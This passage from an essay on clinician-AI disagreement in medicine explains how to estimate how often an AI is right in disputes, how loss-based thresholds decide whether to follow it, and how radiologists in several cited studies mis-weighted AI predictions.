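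But if the radiologists in the comparison group also knew their patients' histories, *q* already reflects the average benefit of that knowledge. A radiologist who lowers *q* further because she knows the history and the AI doesn't is counting the same advantage twice. Only unusual information, such as an earlier scan that shows the same spot, justifies a further change. The adjustment can also favor the AI if, for instance, it has read 20 years of records that the doctor had no time to read.

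### When the dispute is about what to do

Some disagreements would remain even if both sides knew all the facts. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) defines a disagreement as a case where the AI's output differs from the course of action the clinician prefers. It criticizes three general policies: deferring to the AI, overruling it and asking for a second human opinion. It argues that people should first work out what kind of disagreement they have.

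In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old patient whose symptoms could come from the heart or the digestive system. The physician suspects the digestive system and recommends follow-up outside the hospital. The AI gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission. They argue that decisions like this also involve the patient's values and attitudes to risk, so accuracy is only one consideration.

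They are right that *q* can't settle all of this, but it can help with the factual dispute in their example. The patient either has a dangerous heart condition or doesn't, and the hospital can look up how often the AI has been right about that when a physician disagreed. Both sides should therefore be asked for the probability of a heart condition separately from their recommendation. If both say 10%, and one would admit the patient and the other would not, they agree about the facts. It would make no sense to call either recommendation accurate, and the patient's own view of the risk should count for a great deal.

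When a question calls for professional judgment, such as whether a medical note is complete enough, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend showing where the AI's opinion falls within the range of clinicians' opinions. This shows readers whether the AI's view is unusual without deciding which side is right.

Moral and political disputes are even harder. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions, such as whether humans have souls. Ann can't judge how reliable Beth is on abortion without relying on her own answers to those questions. Knowing that Beth is good at mathematics wouldn't help, because they may also disagree about which abilities make someone good at ethics. In such cases, he thinks the rule gives no definite answer. People are in much the same position when an AI contradicts an ethicist, because its record on X-rays or exams doesn't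 measure its moral judgment.

### How high *q* must be to follow the AI

Even for a purely factual dispute, the side that is more likely to be right is not always the one to follow. Let *L*ₐ be the loss from following the AI when it is wrong, and *L*ₑ the loss from following the expert when the expert is wrong. In a yes-or-no dispute, following the AI has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*ₐ, and following the expert has an expected loss of *qL*ₑ. The first is smaller when

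*q* > *L*ₐ/(*L*ₐ + *L*ₑ).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Now suppose that missing a cancer is 20 times worse than recalling a healthy woman for more tests. (The 20 is only an example.)

| Who sees cancer | Loss from wrongly following the AI | Loss from wrongly following the expert | Follow the AI if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1 (needless recall) | 20 (missed cancer) | 5% |
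| Only the expert | 20 (missed cancer) | 1 (needless recall) | 95% |

Both thresholds amount to the same policy of recalling the woman if her chance of having cancer is above about 5%, although they look very different.

With the Singapore results adjusted for screening, we wouldn't recall the woman under this policy, whether only the AI or only the consultant sees cancer. When only the AI sees cancer, it is right 1% of the time, which is below the 5% cutoff, so we follow the consultant. When only the consultant sees cancer, the AI is right 98% of the time, which is above the 95% cutoff, so we follow the AI. Recalling women on the AI's word alone would make sense only if a missed cancer were about 100 times worse than a needless recall, and on the consultant's word alone only if it were about 51 times worse. In the original test set, where half the women had cancer, we would recall them in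 both situations under the same policy.

However, a group average can hide cases well above the threshold. In Stockholm, radiologists recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged, but 22% of those they recalled had cancer. A screening program with a 5% threshold should therefore separate the AI's strongest warnings from the rest.

The threshold also helps determine when a closer match is unnecessary. In the fracture example, all four groups had a *q* of at least 30%, and their lower limits were all above 20%. If the threshold is 20%, the hospital should follow the AI whichever group it uses. If the threshold is 40%, the choice of group matters, because two of the ranges include 40% and another lies entirely below it.

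#### Whose losses count

Experts' past decisions can show how they weigh the two kinds of mistake. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from radiologists' recommendations that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed abnormality. That implies a threshold for siding with the AI of 33% when only the AI reports something and 67% when only the radiologist does.

Those decisions may also reflect the doctors' own interests. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a clinician who thinks a lump in the thyroid is a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to unnecessary and harmful treatment. A clinician who overrides it must document and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be legally liable if the AI was right. A clinician who includes these burdens in *L*ₑ will follow the AI at a lower *q* than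 the patient's interests would justify. Writing down the losses in advance makes this easier to notice.

#### Finding out more first

There is often a third option, such as another test. A test that always settled the dispute would be worth doing if its harm and expense were less than the expected loss from the better of the two choices. In the cancer example, if only the AI sees cancer and *q* is 1%, following the expert has an expected loss of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 needless recalls. Near the 5% threshold, the expected loss is almost one needless recall, so checking is most valuable there.

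A second opinion is less useful because it can be wrong, and it is useless if it can't change the decision. Jongsma and Sand discuss a proposal to require another physician's opinion whenever a physician and an AI disagree. They note that this assumes two physicians should be more confident when they agree. In the data from Berger and colleagues, a second person's verdict raised the AI's chance of being right only from 62% to 68%, or lowered it to 50%. With a threshold of 40%, following the AI would be the right choice either way, so asking the second person would be pointless.

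When a question has more than two possible answers, both sides may be wrong. If every wrong answer is equally harmful, those cases don't affect the choice between the two sides, and it is better to follow the AI when *q* × *L*ₑ is larger than *q*ₑ × *L*ₐ, where *q*ₑ is the share of disagreements in which the expert is right. If *q* and *q*ₑ are both small, it is usually better to look for a third answer.

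### How experts respond in practice

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how far people are from making these calculations correctly. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's history. The radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The reference answer was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, so any mistake those five shared would count as correct.

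The AI did better than 78% of the radiologists at distinguishing patients with an abnormality from those without one. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their assessments were no more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

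#### Too little weight

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion. In terms of odds, the model is

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)*ᵇ* × (radiologist's own odds)*ᵈ*.

The strength of a piece of evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. Someone who combined the AI's evidence with their own opinion correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for *b*, the weight on the AI, and 0.88 for *d*, the weight on the radiologists' own opinion, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than themselves.

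Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by 10. The probability should rise to 71%, but with the fitted values it rises only to 35%.

#### Treating shared evidence as new

Giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its help but would not make anyone's assessments worse. The harm came from the radiologists' second mistake, which was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

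For example, a radiologist who sees a dark shadow should expect the AI to give a high probability. If it gives 40%, that may be a reason for doubt, because the AI based that lower probability on the same shadow. But 40% is well above the probability for an average patient, so a radiologist who considers that number alone will treat it as further support for the diagnosis. The researchers estimate that the AI's prediction would push radiologists in the wrong direction like this in 22.5% of the assessments. In those cases, seeing the prediction moved their probabilities about 4 percentage points further from the reference.

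Using a measured *q* avoids this mistake. This figure is how often the AI was right when it and a radiologist disagreed, so it already reflects how much the two rely on the same image features. The experiment didn't test whether radiologists would make better decisions if they knew *q*. The participants received information about the AI's accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients before starting, but they still made both mistakes.

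Based on how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would usually be better to leave a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. For one common abnormality, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without the AI, if missing it is harmful enough. The AI was a program published in 2019 that gives only probabilities, and the researchers caution that their conclusion may not apply to generative AI, which can also explain its answer.

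Training experts to judge their own accuracy might help too. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their accuracy gained more from AI assistance. Records of past disagreements could show experts how often they were right.

#### Responses in a working hospital

Experts may behave differently when they use the same AI every day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists checked for blood clots in the lungs, before and after a large hospital system introduced an AI. The radiologists accepted 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning it. The rejection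 rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't show whether the rejected results were wrong.

Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all. Some of this variation could be reasonable, since *q* is lower against a more accurate radiologist. But their skill would have to differ greatly to justify such different habits, and the researchers found no clear relationship between experience and how often a radiologist agreed with the AI.

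Follow-up scans are limited evidence of who was right. After radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported, the AI and the radiologists both reported no clot on 54% of the scans repeated within 30 days. This doesn't show that the AI was right in 54% of those disputes, because treatment may have dissolved some of the clots by then, and only 3.8% of all patients had a second scan. A blinded re-reading of a random sample of the original scans, like the one in the Canary Islands, would be better evidence.
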